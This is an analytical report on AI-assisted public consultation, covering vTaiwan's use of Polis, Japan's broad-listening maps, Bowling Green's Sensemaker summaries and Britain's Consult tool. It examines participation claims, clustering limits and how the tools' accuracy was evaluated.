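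The 200,000 figure is also doubtful as a count of participants. MIT Technology Review describes it as the number of people who had taken part in a vTaiwan discussion, and Plurality as the number of users at the platform's peak. But People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* gives 200,000 as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020. Even if all 26 cases had attracted as many people as the Uber consultation, and nobody had joined twice, the total would be about 45,000. The larger number may include people who read, watched or subscribed without voting.

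### Decline and a smaller revival

The government never had a legal duty to respond to vTaiwan. Jason Hsu, a former activist and legislator who helped create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". A clause in a proposed Digital Communications Act would have required the cabinet to respond to citizen-led forums like it, but parliament didn't pass the act.

The administration that took office in 2016 also limited vTaiwan to digital issues, reasoning that people who cared about them would be comfortable with an online platform. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, thought vTaiwan should have tackled pension and labour reform, which mattered to far more people. Noveck quotes Hsu's later remark that the platform had not handled a major decision since 2018.

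The work was also hard to sustain. In March 2024 vTaiwan contributors found a draft of the Plurality book that attributed the platform's "relative decline" to the effort required, its narrow scope and the lack of a government mandate. One of them asked whether the group should help revise the passage (g0v chat archive, 2024). *Yasuno Team Taiwan Debriefing*, AI-written notes on a Japanese team's visit to Taiwan, also mentions the burden of managing and facilitating online discussions.

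Tang judged vTaiwan by what grew out of it. By January 2020, a network of civil servants called participation officers had taken 60 cases through a similar process. A government platform called Join had also adopted parts of the process, and had more than 10 million visitors in a country of 23 million. vTaiwan never had Join's rule that, if a petition gets more than 5,000 signatures, an agency that agrees to take part must explain point by point why it accepts or rejects the proposal.

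Join has used Polis as well. More than 10,000 people voted in a consultation on a petition to punish drunk drivers, sexual offenders and child abusers by caning. Participants initially split into three groups, who supported caning, opposed it, or thought it too lenient. They eventually agreed on statements about preventing the crimes, for instance by fitting alcohol locks to cars. A yes-or-no petition would not have revealed this agreement. In 2018 these ideas were still being considered for legislation.

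vTaiwan itself has continued as a volunteer project without direct government support. Since 2024 its five to seven active contributors have run meetups that attract about 50 people each, mostly well-educated and between 20 and 40 years old. Its organisers told People Powered that Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission had used some of their feedback in its recommendations on a draft AI law. A proposal about the country's new anti-fraud law also passed the threshold on Join, which led to a follow-up meeting planned for October 2025. The organisers say they have no figures on how many policies their work has directly shaped.

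The group now uses LLMs to summarise what each Polis group believes, and participants vote on whether the summaries are accurate. It has also found that a model can easily change a person's meaning. At an event about fraud, the organisers used an AI tool to remove offensive or emotional wording from participants' opinions. One participant had used a Mandarin word that can mean either an ordinary driver or a person who withdraws cash for fraudsters. The tool replaced it with "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused the other participants.

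### Japan's broad listening

In Japan the maps begin with free text, so the same risk is present from the start of the analysis. Supporters call the approach broad listening, the reverse of broadcasting, because one organisation tries to hear from many people. The best-known early tool was Talk to the City, open-source software released by the AI Objectives Institute, an American non-profit.

If a resident writes, "The last bus leaves too early, and I can't find a nursery place," an LLM first splits this into two opinions, one about buses and one about childcare. A second model converts each opinion into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The software then reduces these lists to two dimensions, groups neighbouring opinions into clusters and asks an LLM to name and summarise each cluster. The reader sees a map of coloured dots. Japanese developers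 later adapted the software into Kouchou AI, which arranges the clusters in levels, so that a broad theme such as transport can contain narrower ones.

An organiser can analyse survey answers, letters or social media posts that already exist, so people don't have to visit a special website or vote on anything. This suits a campaign with little time, and Takahiro Anno, a software engineer and science-fiction writer, used the approach when running for governor of Tokyo in 2024. Anno's team used Talk to the City to find out what people were discussing online and published the manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to one another's code. Anno finished fifth, with about 155,000 votes.

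Tokyo's metropolitan government then used broad listening for its long-term strategy for 2050. In *Bowling Green*, the engineer Nishio likens this to the use of AI to summarise residents' ideas for the future of an American city.

In 2025 Anno founded a political party, Team Mirai, and won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament. The party won 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026. During its campaigns, it invited people to discuss its manifesto with a chatbot, which could turn their suggestions into proposed edits.

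These election results are evidence of the party's appeal, but only weak evidence of the maps' influence. A voter might have liked its candidates or its tax policy without knowing about broad listening. Establishing an effect on policy would require tracing a commitment back to particular comments. This is feasible for a manifesto on GitHub, which stores each proposed edit along with the decision to accept or reject it, but a cluster map provides no such record. If a city already plans to improve its buses and the map contains a large cluster about buses, the two will match even if no official looked at the map.

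### How the two maps can mislead

The maps look alike, but their dots stand for different things.

| | Polis | Talk to the City and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| One dot | A participant | An opinion that an LLM extracted from a text |
| Dots lie close together when | People voted alike | Texts have similar meanings |
| A large group means | Many participants voted alike | Many extracted opinions resemble one another |
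| Missing information | Votes on statements a person didn't see | Views that nobody wrote down or the LLM missed |

On a text map, the size of a cluster depends partly on how much each person writes. Suppose 90 residents each send one sentence about buses, while 10 members of a campaign group each send a long letter making 12 points about a new road. The map will have 90 dots about buses and 120 about the road, even though nine times as many people wrote about buses. An analyst could correct for this by counting the people in each cluster, but it is difficult to tell reliably who wrote what when posts are anonymous. Polis gives each participant one dot however many votes they cast, although someone who uses two devices may appear twice.

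Closeness on a text map doesn't necessarily mean agreement either. "The city should build the road" and "The city should not build the road" are about the same subject and use nearly the same words, so they can easily land in one cluster. The cluster shows that people care about the road, but an official would have to read the comments or hold a vote to find out whether they want it built.

Both maps lose information by reducing many dimensions to two. Small and colleagues report that in the Uber consultation, the horizontal axis captured 22% of the variation in votes and the vertical axis 6.2%. The map therefore omits nearly 72% of the variation, so two people who appear side by side could disagree about many of the statements. Grossi (2026) adds in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that PCA was not designed for binary data such as agree-or-disagree votes.

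Missing votes were an equally large problem in that consultation. A table of 1,238 people and 98 statements has about 121,000 cells, but participants cast only 47,539 votes. Even if all those votes belonged in the table, the software would have had to fill more than 60% of it with averages. Each average comes from whoever happened to see the statement, so if most of them were Uber supporters, the software would fill in a mildly pro-Uber vote for taxi drivers who never saw it. Group-aware consensus avoids this problem because it counts only real votes, but it becomes unreliable when few members of a group have voted. For example, a group with only two voters gets a factor of 0.75 if both agree.

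The number of groups also depends partly on the software. Polis sorts participants into two to five groups, so even people who broadly agree will normally appear as at least two camps. Gelauff found that it reported exactly two groups in 85 of 114 conversations. Each calculation starts from the previous one, so the result depends on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes without this history, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually increasing. Gelauff doesn't claim the new numbers are more correct. But outsiders who download every vote still can't reproduce the official groups, which is a serious weakness in a tool that publishes its code and often its data.

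Moats and Tseng argue that participants in the Uber case formed a spectrum, which the software split into two groups. Many people in the "anti-Uber" group liked its prices and flexible jobs, while many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted compulsory insurance. They suggest that Polis could always look for at least three groups, which might reveal more nuance but could also produce a third group where only two exist. Grossi also points out that some people end up far from the centre of their own group, which then represents their views poorly.

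The developers accept much of this. In the Computational Democracy Project's documentation for Polis, *Opinion Group* states that there is no one "right way" to detect groups, and *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges a dispute over whether Polis is a survey or a tool for building consensus. This dispute affects whether participants should see the map while they vote. Seeing it may help them find common ground, but a pollster would worry that it influences their answers. Organisers can hide the map, but Small and colleagues noted that nobody had yet studied how much difference this makes.

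## Bowling Green and "We the People": AI summaries of what residents said

Warren County, Kentucky, whose largest city is Bowling Green, had about 150,000 residents at the end of 2025 and expects 233,000 by 2050. In early 2025 the county asked the public what the area should become, using Polis, the software vTaiwan used. People wrote short anonymous statements and voted on one another's. Sensemaker, an LLM tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, then sorted the statements into topics and summarised them.

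Bowling Green had held a Polis consultation in 2018 without an LLM. Comparing the two consultations gives a rough idea of what the AI contributed.

### The 2025 consultation

The consultation, What Could BG Be?, was part of a longer planning project called BG 2050. Doug Gorman, the county's judge-executive (its elected head), began the project in 2023 with a workshop for about 40 local leaders. According to Warren County's *The BG2050 Initiative* (2026), the project grew to around 100 people, who formed eight volunteer groups on subjects such as housing, infrastructure and tourism. Innovation Engine, a local strategy firm, organised the work for the county.

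The publicity was mostly on paper and in person. *BG 2050* (Horowitz, 2025) describes a special edition of the local newspaper set in 2050, with a front-page story about a sinkhole swallowing the university's arena. The newspaper printed 20,000 copies, and volunteers wearing sandwich boards handed them out. The public library promoted the website through its mobile services, and organisers visited churches and mosques. They also recruited "listening partners", local organisations that promised to consider the results.

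Adults who lived, worked, played or stayed in the region could take part from 14 February to 17 March. The website opened with statements from the volunteer groups, so the first visitors had something to vote on. Volunteer moderators checked each new statement, mainly to remove duplicates and personal information, and Innovation Engine confirmed their decisions. By default, Polis hides a statement from other participants until a moderator accepts it, according to The Computational Democracy Project. The published totals don't include the number of rejected statements.

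The organisers had people translate the voting page into the nine languages most common in the county's emergency calls, and Google Translate translated the statements.

Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, the official results report, counts 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes, or about 131 votes each. The average participant voted on little more than 3% of the 3,940 ideas, compared with nearly 40% in Taiwan's Uber consultation. Polis fills in missing votes with averages before it draws the map of opinion groups, so the Bowling Green map is based on much less complete data.

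The bug that Gelauff found in how Polis chooses which statements to show dates from March 2025. If it was active before the consultation closed, statements submitted in the last two weeks didn't get the priority that new statements usually get.

### How Sensemaker works

Sensemaker first asks an LLM, in this case Google's Gemini, to identify the topics and subtopics across all the statements. It then sends the statements back in batches, and the model assigns each one to one or more topics. For example, a statement such as "Add sidewalks near the elementary school so children can walk there" could go under both pedestrian infrastructure and schools. If an assignment fails, the software tries again.

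The model then describes up to five themes for each subtopic separately. It condenses these descriptions into topic summaries and then into an overview.

Votes matter only in the sections on common ground and differences of opinion. For these, the software calculates which statements have the clearest agreement or disagreement and ignores any with fewer than 20 votes. The model summarises the selected statements and cites them, so a reader can look up the original wording and vote counts. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* sets out what goes into each part:

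| Part of the summary | Wording of statements | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Topics and subtopics | Yes | No |
| Themes and overview | Yes | No |
| Common ground and differences | Yes, for the selected statements | Yes, to select them |
| Agreement level of a subtopic | No | Yes |

The distinction is easy to miss in the finished report. One of its AI-written highlights describes "strong support for expanding arts and culture offerings". If Polygraph followed the documented steps, the model wrote that sentence from residents' proposals, without using the votes. Many suggestions for a concert hall indicate interest, but other residents could still have voted against the idea.

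Sensemaker rates the level of agreement on each subtopic relative to the others. A subtopic can therefore be rated "low" even if most people agreed with most of its statements, as long as other subtopics had more agreement.

Sorting ideas into topics can also make a concern look smaller than it is. The report puts 21 ideas about homelessness under housing and another 59 under public safety and services. An official who read only the housing section would find about a quarter of the ideas about homelessness.

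### What people checked

Jigsaw checked the summaries for hallucinations (claims that the statements don't support) by hand and with automated graders. It also ran the sorting step repeatedly and found that statements went to the same topics about 90% of the time. At that rate, about 390 of Bowling Green's ideas might change topics if the software ran again. Consistent sorting can also be wrong, and the documentation gives no error rate. These checks don't test whether the summaries preserve minority views, which a later benchmark called DeliberationBank examines.

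According to Google, Sensemaker's developers had built and tested it for English. Ideas submitted in Spanish were therefore at extra risk of distortion, either from machine translation or from a summariser that had not been tested for Spanish.

Readers had better safeguards than in many consultations. Polygraph marked the AI-written passages with asterisks and warned people to verify the conclusions before using them in decisions. The organisers also released all the ideas and votes, so a resident could search for homelessness, find all 80 ideas and compare them with the summary.

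### Did one in ten residents take part?

Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI*, a page for prospective customers, puts the turnout at one in ten Bowling Green residents. Gorman and Jigsaw's chief executive, Yasmin Green, made the same claim in a Washington Examiner op-ed, *Coastal elites talk AI. Middle America puts it to work*. Woodruff and Carlson put it at about 10% in *How a Kentucky community is using AI*, on American public television.

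The figure comes from dividing 7,890 by the city's population of roughly 76,000. But the invitation covered the wider region, and turnout was about 5% of the county's 150,000 residents. The share of adults would be somewhat higher, but some participants may have been commuters or visitors who don't live in the county.

Five per cent is still a large turnout for a local planning exercise. Gorman told Woodruff and Carlson that a typical town hall meeting attracts 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. It is harder to tell whether the 7,890 participants resembled the residents who didn't take part.

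Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, writes that the participants' demographics "closely mirrored the community", but gives no figures. According to the official report, the organisers captured no personal information and stored no demographic data. Nobody can therefore compare the participants' ages, incomes or home areas with the census. The participants were self-selected, and although the organisers tried to reach mosques and immigrant groups, that outreach doesn't show who voted.

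The television report gives some evidence that the format suited people who can't attend meetings. Laura Torres, who had recently moved into a Habitat for Humanity house, pointed out that people could vote before work or during a lunch break. Dore Hunt, a dairy farmer who had given up on planning meetings, said the project had renewed their interest in speaking up. Both accounts are plausible, but Torres may be the more typical participant, because the county's 2026 plan lists Hunt and two of the other three residents in the report as members of its volunteer groups.

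### What changed between 2018 and 2025

The local newspaper and the American Assembly, a public-affairs institute at Columbia University, organised the earlier exercise. It followed a similar pattern. Online voting took place in February 2018, and *First-ever civic assembly gives residents chance to be heard* (Sergent, 2018) announced that a public meeting and a workshop would follow. The 2018 totals below come from *Civic Assembly reveals consensus on many issues* (Bowling Green Daily News, 2018).

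| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 11 days | 33 days |
| Participants | 2,026 | 7,890 |
| Participants per day | 184 | 239 |
| Statements | 609 | 3,940 |
| Votes | 225,460 | 1,034,868 |
| Votes per participant | 111 | 131 |
| Share of statements an average participant voted on | 18% | 3% |
| LLM summary | No | Yes |

Almost four times as many people took part in 2025, but the website was open for three times as long. Participation per day rose by about 30%, and votes per person by 18%. These comparisons are crude, since turnout usually varies from day to day and the area's population had grown.

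Sensemaker can't have attracted many of the extra participants directly, because it produced the public report after voting closed. Publicity is a more likely explanation. The organisers relied on the newspaper in 2018 too, and The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization* credits the newspaper for the high turnout, about 3% of the city's population. In 2025, about a hundred volunteers, the library, local radio and many other organisations helped the newspaper.

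Machine translation could have brought in people who don't read English, although the published totals aren't broken down by language. AI may also have helped indirectly by making the organisers less wary of a large response, since a team that expects to read every comment by hand has a reason to keep the consultation small. In StateScoop's *Kentucky city wraps AI project collecting community planning feedback*, Sam Ford, a co-founder of Innovation Engine who had also worked on the 2018 exercise, said that results become harder to use as more people respond.

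The clearest gain was speed, as Sensemaker can produce a report within minutes. Processing 1,000 statements cost less than a dollar in April 2025, so running the model for Bowling Green probably cost only a few dollars. People still had to run the outreach, moderate the statements and design the report.

Google reports that local leaders estimated they saved an average of 28 days each. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many leaders answered or what they would have done otherwise. A college dean who would never have read the 3,940 comments didn't save 28 days, but may have learned something new from the summary.

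AI summaries weren't necessary for finding consensus. In 2018, only 2% to 3% of voters disagreed with statements about better traffic flow or more competition among cable companies, and Ford concluded that few issues divided the town. The 2025 exercise led to much the same conclusion, based on many more statements.

### How much did residents agree?

More than half of the 2025 proposals won at least 80% agreement, according to Woodruff and Carlson. This is encouraging in a politically divided country, but people were voting on wishes, and one like "Improve and beautify Old Louisville Road" is easy to support when it doesn't mention the cost or the other roads that would have to wait. Opinion was more mixed when proposals for cycling or walking routes involved large tax increases or less room for cars.

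Some of the most impressive results had few votes. Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* (2025) lists five statements that nobody opposed, including the one about Old Louisville Road. Each had between 28 and 58 agreeing votes, while the average idea had about 263 votes of all kinds. Even if the voters had been a random sample, which they weren't, 28 votes in favour and none against would be compatible with about one in ten people disagreeing.

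Gorman called the exercise the largest town hall in America, although participants couldn't reply to one another. Gorman saw anonymity as an advantage because people could support an idea without knowing it came from a neighbour they disliked. That may well have made voting fairer, but voting isn't deliberation. Discussion took place in the volunteer groups, which met monthly and included many business owners, officials and heads of local organisations.

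### From the votes to a plan

The subheading of MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) calls government action "the real test". Google wrote that local leaders had begun planning to act within a month. Two documents from April 2026 give better evidence because they contain proposals and priorities.

One is a preferences analysis for the county's 2027 comprehensive plan, which will guide zoning and public investment. It sorts ideas by a Consensus Index, which measures how evenly support or opposition is spread across groups of voters. If 85% of one group and 80% of another like an idea, it counts as broad positive consensus. An idea that both groups dislike counts as shared negative sentiment, and one that wins 90% in one group and 20% in the other is polarised. (These percentages are illustrations. The methodology gives no formula or cut-off points, so outsiders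 can't recalculate the index.)

The analysis reports opposition as well as support. Residents disliked branding Bowling Green an "AI capital", for example, and opposed more billboards along the interstate. They wanted sewers and drainage in place before new development. Planners can use findings like these when they write rules.

But the votes are only one of its two main sources. The other is the volunteer groups' work, and the analysts paid special attention to ideas that appeared in both. Members of those groups also sit on the committee that checks how the findings enter the plan. An idea that was popular with the public but didn't interest the volunteers could therefore be at a disadvantage in both the analysis and the committee's review.

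The other document is the BG 2050 strategic plan, which went to the Fiscal Court, the county's governing body, on 30 April. The volunteer groups reviewed the public results, combined them with their own ideas and submitted reports. Guided by a steering committee of city, county, planning and Chamber of Commerce representatives, Innovation Engine then condensed the reports into nine initiatives. The table compares the initiatives with the published summaries of public input.

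| Initiative | Related public input | Proposals missing from the public summaries |
|---|---|---|
| A shared story for the region | 237 ideas on community pride and image | An ambassador programme |
| Attracting new kinds of talent | Better-paid jobs, a more varied economy | A concierge service for possible newcomers |
| Support for innovation | Help for start-ups and small businesses | Local investment funds |
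| Lifelong learning | Well-funded schools, adult education | A "skills passport" |
| Career pathways | Internships and apprenticeships | Part-time roles for retirees |
| Land use and infrastructure | Farmland protection, more varied housing | A land trust |
| Quality of life | The riverfront, music venues, family attractions | A place on the Bourbon Trail, a larger convention centre |
| Wellness | More specialist and mental health care | A council to review policies for their effects on health |
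| Five-year plans | None directly | Milestones and repeated consultations |

The initiatives on land use and quality of life match the votes most closely. The regional story and the five-year plans seem to be mainly the leaders' work, and the rest reflect both. Individual residents may have suggested some of the proposals in the right-hand column, since a summary of 3,940 ideas omits most of them.

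A match between a proposal and the votes doesn't prove that the votes caused the proposal. Warren County's plan doesn't attach vote counts or original statements to its initiatives, so readers can't trace an initiative back to the public. The volunteer groups had also started work before the consultation and supplied its opening statements. As with the moderator's statements in Taiwan's Uber case, some of the ideas the public approved may have been the leaders' own.

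Gorman reported that riverfront redevelopment received over 80% positive feedback, and it is prominent in the plan. But the plan also describes riverside parks and whitewater facilities as already in development, so the votes may have strengthened the case for a project that would have gone ahead anyway.

The strategic plan does not mention flooding, sidewalks or traffic on Scottsville Road, all of which Polygraph's report lists among the subjects that came up often, though it proposes connected greenways and more ways to travel without a car. Traffic was also one of the main points of agreement in the 2018 exercise, and Sergent used Scottsville Road as an example of a local grievance when announcing it.

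The comprehensive plan may cover all three, since roads and drainage are normal subjects for it. Until it does, a resident who voted for less traffic in both 2018 and 2025 has no published explanation of why it isn't among the county's nine priorities. A short table of the most popular ideas, with a response to each, would provide one.

### The data-centre dispute

In June 2026, local governments had to decide how to regulate data centres, which many American towns now oppose. This was a chance to see whether the consultation had changed how officials make decisions.

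City commissioner Dana Beasley-Brown proposed a six-month moratorium to allow time for study, but the commission rejected it three to two (Autry, 2026, *Bowling Green leaders consider data center regulations, reject moratorium*). Two weeks later, the commissioners unanimously approved restrictions on land and water use while protesters chanted outside. Beasley-Brown raised the moratorium again after the public comments (Alcaraz-Monje and Baumgardner, 2026, *Bowling Green commissioners approve restrictions on data centers*). City leaders said no projects were under consideration (Autry, 2026, *Bowling Green city leaders give final approval to zoning restrictions*).

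About a week after the city's vote, the two governments held a public event to answer questions about the rules, too late to influence the city's decision (Alcaraz-Monje and Baumgardner, 2026, *Local community voices concerns about data centers*). The Fiscal Court gave its unanimous approval a few days later. Its rules require data centres to be at least 1,500 feet from residential districts and 500 feet from property lines (Baumgardner, 2026, *Fiscal Court gives final approval to data center regulations*). They also require closed-loop water systems, which reuse cooling water, and plans for decommissioning.

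There is no documented link between the consultation and these rules, although they fit what residents said in 2025 about protecting water and controlling development. Officials could have adopted them in response to the protests, or copied them from another county. The strategic plan, published only weeks before the rules, doesn't mention data centres.

The process looked conventional, with public comments, a protest, votes by elected officials and an information event. Stronger evidence of change would be a public vote on draft rules, held before the commissioners decided and followed by a response to the results. The dispute also shows how quickly a consultation about the next 25 years can go out of date. People can't easily give useful instructions about an issue that hasn't yet reached them, which is a good reason for the repeated consultations the plan recommends.

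Even after the decisions, data centres still dominated many voters' conversations in late October, ahead of the November elections, according to *Data center concerns give grassroots organizing new focus in southcentral Kentucky* (Collins, 2026).

### "We the People"

In November 2025, dozens of local and state officials met in Bowling Green to discuss the consultation's success and "We the People", a national project it had inspired. WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, 'We the People' project* names the project's organisers as Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation. They said strong engagement in Warren County had motivated them to take the idea nationwide.

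A national project can't rely on sandwich boards and a local newspaper to attract participants, but a pollster can recruit a representative sample instead. A claim like "one in ten people took part" then becomes irrelevant.

Influence is harder to reproduce nationally. Bowling Green's county government had asked for the results, and local organisations had promised to read them. A national version would need a similar commitment from Congress, a federal agency or another body with the power to act. Without one, even an accurate summary of participants' views would be closer to an opinion poll than a public consultation.

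When the officials met in November, the evidence from Bowling Green was mainly about turnout and satisfaction. Google had reported that 90% of the local leaders it surveyed understood the community's wishes better. According to Google Cloud's page, 83% of surveyed residents expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan. Google, which developed the tool, reported both results without saying how many people were surveyed. The residents were also predicting the quality of a plan that didn't yet exist, since the county's nine initiatives came out five months after the meeting.

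## Britain's Consult: sorting free-text responses to government consultations

In Bowling Green, officials could compare the AI summary with residents' votes, but a typical British government consultation has no votes. A department publishes a proposal and a list of questions, and people answer in their own words. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports around 600 government consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Officials usually read a sample of the answers, draw up a list of recurring themes, then read the rest and note which themes each answer contains.

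Consult uses an LLM to do most of this sorting. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built the tool and published its code. The team also ran the main evaluations.

### How Consult sorts the answers

DSIT's *Consult*, an official transparency record from May 2025, sets out how the tool sorts responses. Suppose a department proposes to restrict advertisements for unhealthy food. An LLM first labels each written answer as for or against the proposal. It then lists the topics raised in each batch of answers, such as "freedom of choice" or "making healthy food cheaper". Next it merges similar topics into a shorter list and rewords any that take a side. Finally, it assigns each answer the topics that apply and gives a reason for its choice.

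Officials edit the list of themes before Consult sorts the responses. They can merge, split, add or reword themes. After the sorting, a dashboard shows how often each theme occurs and lets staff open the original responses.

| Step | How a person can correct an error | What may still pass unseen |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM proposes themes | Officials compare the list with a longer draft and sample answers | A point that never became a theme |
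| Officials edit the themes | Colleagues discuss each change | Two different arguments merged under one name |
| The LLM assigns answers to themes | A reviewer ticks or unticks themes | A wrong label on an answer nobody checks |
| Staff use the dashboard | They open the original answers | An answer filed under a theme they don't open |

A missing theme is the hardest error to catch later. In Consult's first live test, a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, the LLM could label an answer "Other" if no theme fitted. It did so 47 times, while the officials who checked its work did so 793 times. The real gap was smaller, because some officials used "Other" for negative comments or because they had overlooked an existing theme. But an official who relied on the dashboard would have had little warning that the list of themes was incomplete.

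The officials' editing caused some of these gaps. When they reviewed the answers they had marked "Other", they often found a suitable theme on the LLM's longer draft list. They concluded they should have changed the LLM's themes less. They also found the editing exhausting, partly because they couldn't alter the list after signing it off and so felt it had to be perfect. Makinson and colleagues concede that this part of the process "would not scale well".

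### Scoring one response

The evaluations rely on the F1 score, which the D-Agree team also used. Suppose an official decides that a response contains themes A, B and C, while Consult assigns A, B and D. Two of Consult's three themes are correct, so its precision is 2/3. It also found two of the official's three themes, so its recall is 2/3. F1 combines the two:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67**

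If Consult had assigned only A and B, it would have scored 0.8, because it would have missed one theme without adding a wrong one. It would have scored 0 if it had assigned only D. The evaluators calculate F1 for each response and average the scores, so a long letter with ten themes counts no more than a one-line reply.

### The live evaluations

The Scottish consultation asked how to regulate procedures such as lip fillers and laser hair removal. It drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Six officials divided up the answers to six open questions and checked Consult's labels on every answer.

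Consult then sorted answers for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed how England and Wales regulate their water companies. A UK government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results.

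The largest evaluation concerned a plan to reform disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) for the Department for Work and Pensions describes how 125 reviewers checked labels on answers to 17 questions. Two people reviewed each of the first 17,000 answers, and one person reviewed each of a further 70,738.

| Consultation | F1, Consult against reviewers | F1, reviewers against each other | Answers on which the reviewer kept all of Consult's labels |
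|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured | 60% |
| Water | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.74 | Not in the press release |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 | 73% |

Scores in the Scottish consultation varied widely between answers. If 60% of answers scored 1 and the overall average was 0.76, the other 40% must have averaged about 0.4. So when reviewers changed an answer's labels, they tended to change a lot. Replacing the only theme on a short answer, for example, gives a score of 0.

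Makinson and colleagues argue that officials care more about the order of the themes than about exact counts, and that the order hardly changed. This is true of most questions. On the question they use as an illustration, no theme moved more than one place, but the most common theme changed. Consult found theme A in 318 answers and theme B in 277, while the reviewers found A in 250 and B in 329. On two other questions, a theme moved five places in a list of 16.

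A perfect score is unrealistic because people disagree about themes too. In an earlier evaluation, two reviewers chose exactly the same themes for 62% of answers, with an F1 of 0.81. People also make careless mistakes that software doesn't. In DSIT's first test, the human labellers skipped answers, misplaced labels or misapplied the instructions in 29 of 1,200 cases.

### Reviewers who start from the AI's labels

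In the disability benefits consultation, Consult agreed with a reviewer more often than two reviewers agreed with each other. The Incubator for AI concludes that the tool's sorting is at least as good as human sorting. However, the reviewers started from Consult's labels and decided whether to change them, which favours Consult in two ways.

One reason is that people tend to accept a suggestion that looks reasonable. The other is that two reviewers who change Consult's labels independently will agree with each other less than with Consult, whatever the quality of its labels. Suppose each changes the labels on 20 answers out of 100. Each then agrees with Consult on 80 answers, but both leave the labels alone on only about 64, and where both make a change they won't always make the same one. The actual agreement between two reviewers was 65%.

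The comparison also uses different answers for each score, and policy experts gave further feedback on the themes between the two rounds. A smaller exercise within the same evaluation suggests how much such conditions matter. It covered answers sent through a campaign website, including people's descriptions of what losing a disability benefit would do to their lives. In the first round, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second round, with a single reviewer, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls this a marked improvement, but clearer themes or a more accepting reviewer could produce the same increase.

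Tests in which people label answers independently are more informative. In DSIT's first test, two policy advisers sorted 200 answers to each of three questions, and a senior colleague decided which themes were correct. Consult matched the senior colleague 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the advisers. The test used an early version of Consult and a small sample, so the current tool may well do better.

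The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports both kinds of test for a similar tool. The tool's F1 score was 0.75 against labels people had assigned without seeing the AI's work, and 0.93 against AI labels that people had edited. This difference is a good reason to discount scores based on edited AI labels. It doesn't measure precisely how far people defer to the software, because the two tests used different consultations.

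The Department for Transport also cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues that tested the whole process. An LLM generated the themes and assigned answers to them, and the researchers compared its results with those of people who had done both jobs. The best F1 score was 0.45, because the LLM could not assign answers to themes it had missed at the start. Missed themes don't lower the scores in the tests of Consult, because the reviewers and the software work from the same list.

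### Two chances to agree

According to the government's press release on the water consultation, Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These percentages don't measure the same thing, because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

The press release doesn't define agreement. If it means an identical set of themes, Consult's average agreement with the two groups was between 60.5% and 69%. Out of every 100 answers, Consult matched at least one group on 83. It could match both groups only on the 55 answers where they matched each other, so its matches with the two groups total at most 83 + 55 = 138, an average of 69 per group. On the other 45 answers, Consult could match only one group, so at least 38 of the 83 must have matched both. The total is therefore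 at least 83 + 38 = 121, an average of 60.5 per group.

Consult's average agreement with a single group of experts was therefore between 60.5% and 69%, compared with 55% between the groups. The difference is roughly 6 to 14 percentage points, not the 28 that the press release's figures suggest. Neither limit would apply under a looser definition of agreement, such as sharing at least one theme.

The F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82, against 0.74 between the groups, are better evidence because each compares just two sets of labels. They also favour Consult, but if these reviewers started from its labels, both comparisons have the same weakness as the disability benefits comparison.

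The 22 hours of checking can't have covered most of the answers. At the Scottish reviewers' median pace of 23 seconds per answer, 22 hours is enough to check about 3,400. Checking only a sample is reasonable if it was well chosen, but most people who wrote to the Water Commission probably had their answers sorted without an official checking the result.

The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through four campaigns by pressure groups. Only 1,605 people used the official website. The Commission separately considered 970 responses that one campaign sent using a single template. Its policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups.

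### What a count of themes leaves out

The Water Commission asked people which outcome they wanted most from the water system. Of the 361 who chose "other" and explained their answer, about 69 (19%) mentioned nationalisation. Ministers can see from this figure that the subject came up often, but not whether people wanted lower bills, cleaner rivers or an end to dividends. Each of these would call for a different reply.

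Neutral theme names also remove information, because a theme called "nationalisation" could contain answers from both supporters and opponents, as a cluster on the Japanese text maps can. Consult labels support and opposition separately, so staff who look only at the theme count won't see those labels. In DSIT's first test, the labels matched the senior colleague's about 85% of the time.

Counting themes is least suitable when a rare argument is right. If one engineer among 5,000 respondents points out that a proposed standard conflicts with a safety rule, the point should stop the proposal, but as a theme it would account for 0.02% of answers. According to a practitioner's blog post, Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), organisers have often found one stakeholder's insight enough to swing an argument.

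The published evaluations show little about how Consult handles such cases. When the Incubator for AI compared theme rankings for the disability benefits consultation, it left out any theme found in fewer than 5% of answers. On a question with 5,000 answers, Consult could have mislabelled all 200 answers (4%) on one theme without affecting that comparison. The cut-off is sensible because a change of two or three answers can move a small theme several places, but it means the finding of stable rankings applies only to common views.

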